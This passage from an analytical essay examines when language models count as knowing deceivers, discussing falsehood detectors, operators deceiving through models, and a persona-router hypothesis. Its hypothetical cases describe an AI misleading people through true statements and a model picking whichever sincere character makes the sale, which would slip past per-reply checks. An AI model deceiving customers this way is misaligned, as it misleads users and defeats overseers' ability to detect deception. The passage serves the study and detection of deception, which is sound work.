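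Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider detecting known falsehoods instead of intent, which would avoid some of these difficulties. They suggest that this would catch every case of strategic deception, because deceivers need to be able to say things they know are false. But a model that can say such things may not do so every time it deceives. If it misled readers using only true statements, the detector would miss it unless researchers also asked the model afterwards what it had wanted readers to think.

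### The model, the role and the operator

Suppose a company knows that sound can't cross a vacuum, has a model write a page arguing that it can, and publishes the page to mislead people. The company is trying to deceive its readers, whatever the model represents internally. People can lie through machines, as when someone lies to a bank by typing false answers into its cash machine. A probe reading could only help show whether the model is also a deceiver.

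On one refined definition of deception, the deceiver must bring about the evidence that misleads the victim. Getting a friend to read an existing book about vampires in England would not count, but writing the book to mislead the friend would. Ordering a page from a model seems closer to writing the book, since the page exists only because the company wanted readers to believe it.

In other cases, one party has the knowledge and another has the aim. A shop owner might want more sales and never check what the assistant tells customers. The assistant has the list of features, but it may have no aim concerning what customers believe. If it claims a feature that a television lacks, it misleads the customer, but neither party meets all the conditions for knowing deception. The owner could still be negligent for failing to check.

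Judging whether false persuasion is knowing deception may also require distinguishing the model from the characters it plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author who has created a character, the assistant that users talk to. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the character even if it is doubtful whether the underlying model has any. When the assistant writes as someone who firmly believes that sound travels in space, it adds a second character, who is sincere even though the assistant might not be.

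Someone who deceives people by playing a role isn't excused because the character is sincere. An actor who plays a doctor on stage deceives nobody, but one who poses as a doctor and treats hospital patients deceives them, however completely the actor gets into character. Similarly, an assistant that knows sound can't cross a vacuum could deceive readers by playing a character who believes it can, if the assistant expects readers to mistake the character's belief for its own and aims to convince them.

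This reasoning assumes that the assistant is still there behind the role. Marks and colleagues also describe how it might not be. Training could give a model a simple mechanism, which they compare to a router, for choosing which character to play. If developers train the model to keep users engaged, the mechanism might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though no character in it had that goal.

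A model could mislead people in the same way. Suppose a shop's model can play either a careful engineer who believes a television lacks a feature or an enthusiast who believes it has one. Each character says only what it believes. But if training has taught the model to play whichever character makes the sale, customers will tend to hear from the enthusiast. The deception would be in the choice of character, so checking each reply against the character's beliefs would not reveal it.

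Marks and colleagues offer the router as one of several possibilities and are unsure which is right. They also expect such a mechanism to be crude, perhaps little more than pattern-matching, which would make it more like the opossum than the poker player. Researchers could still test whether it used the truth. If the model played the enthusiast equally often for televisions with and without the feature, its choice of character would not depend on the truth. If it played the enthusiast only for televisions that lacked the feature, and the engineer for the others, information about the truth would be guiding the deception even though every character was sincere.
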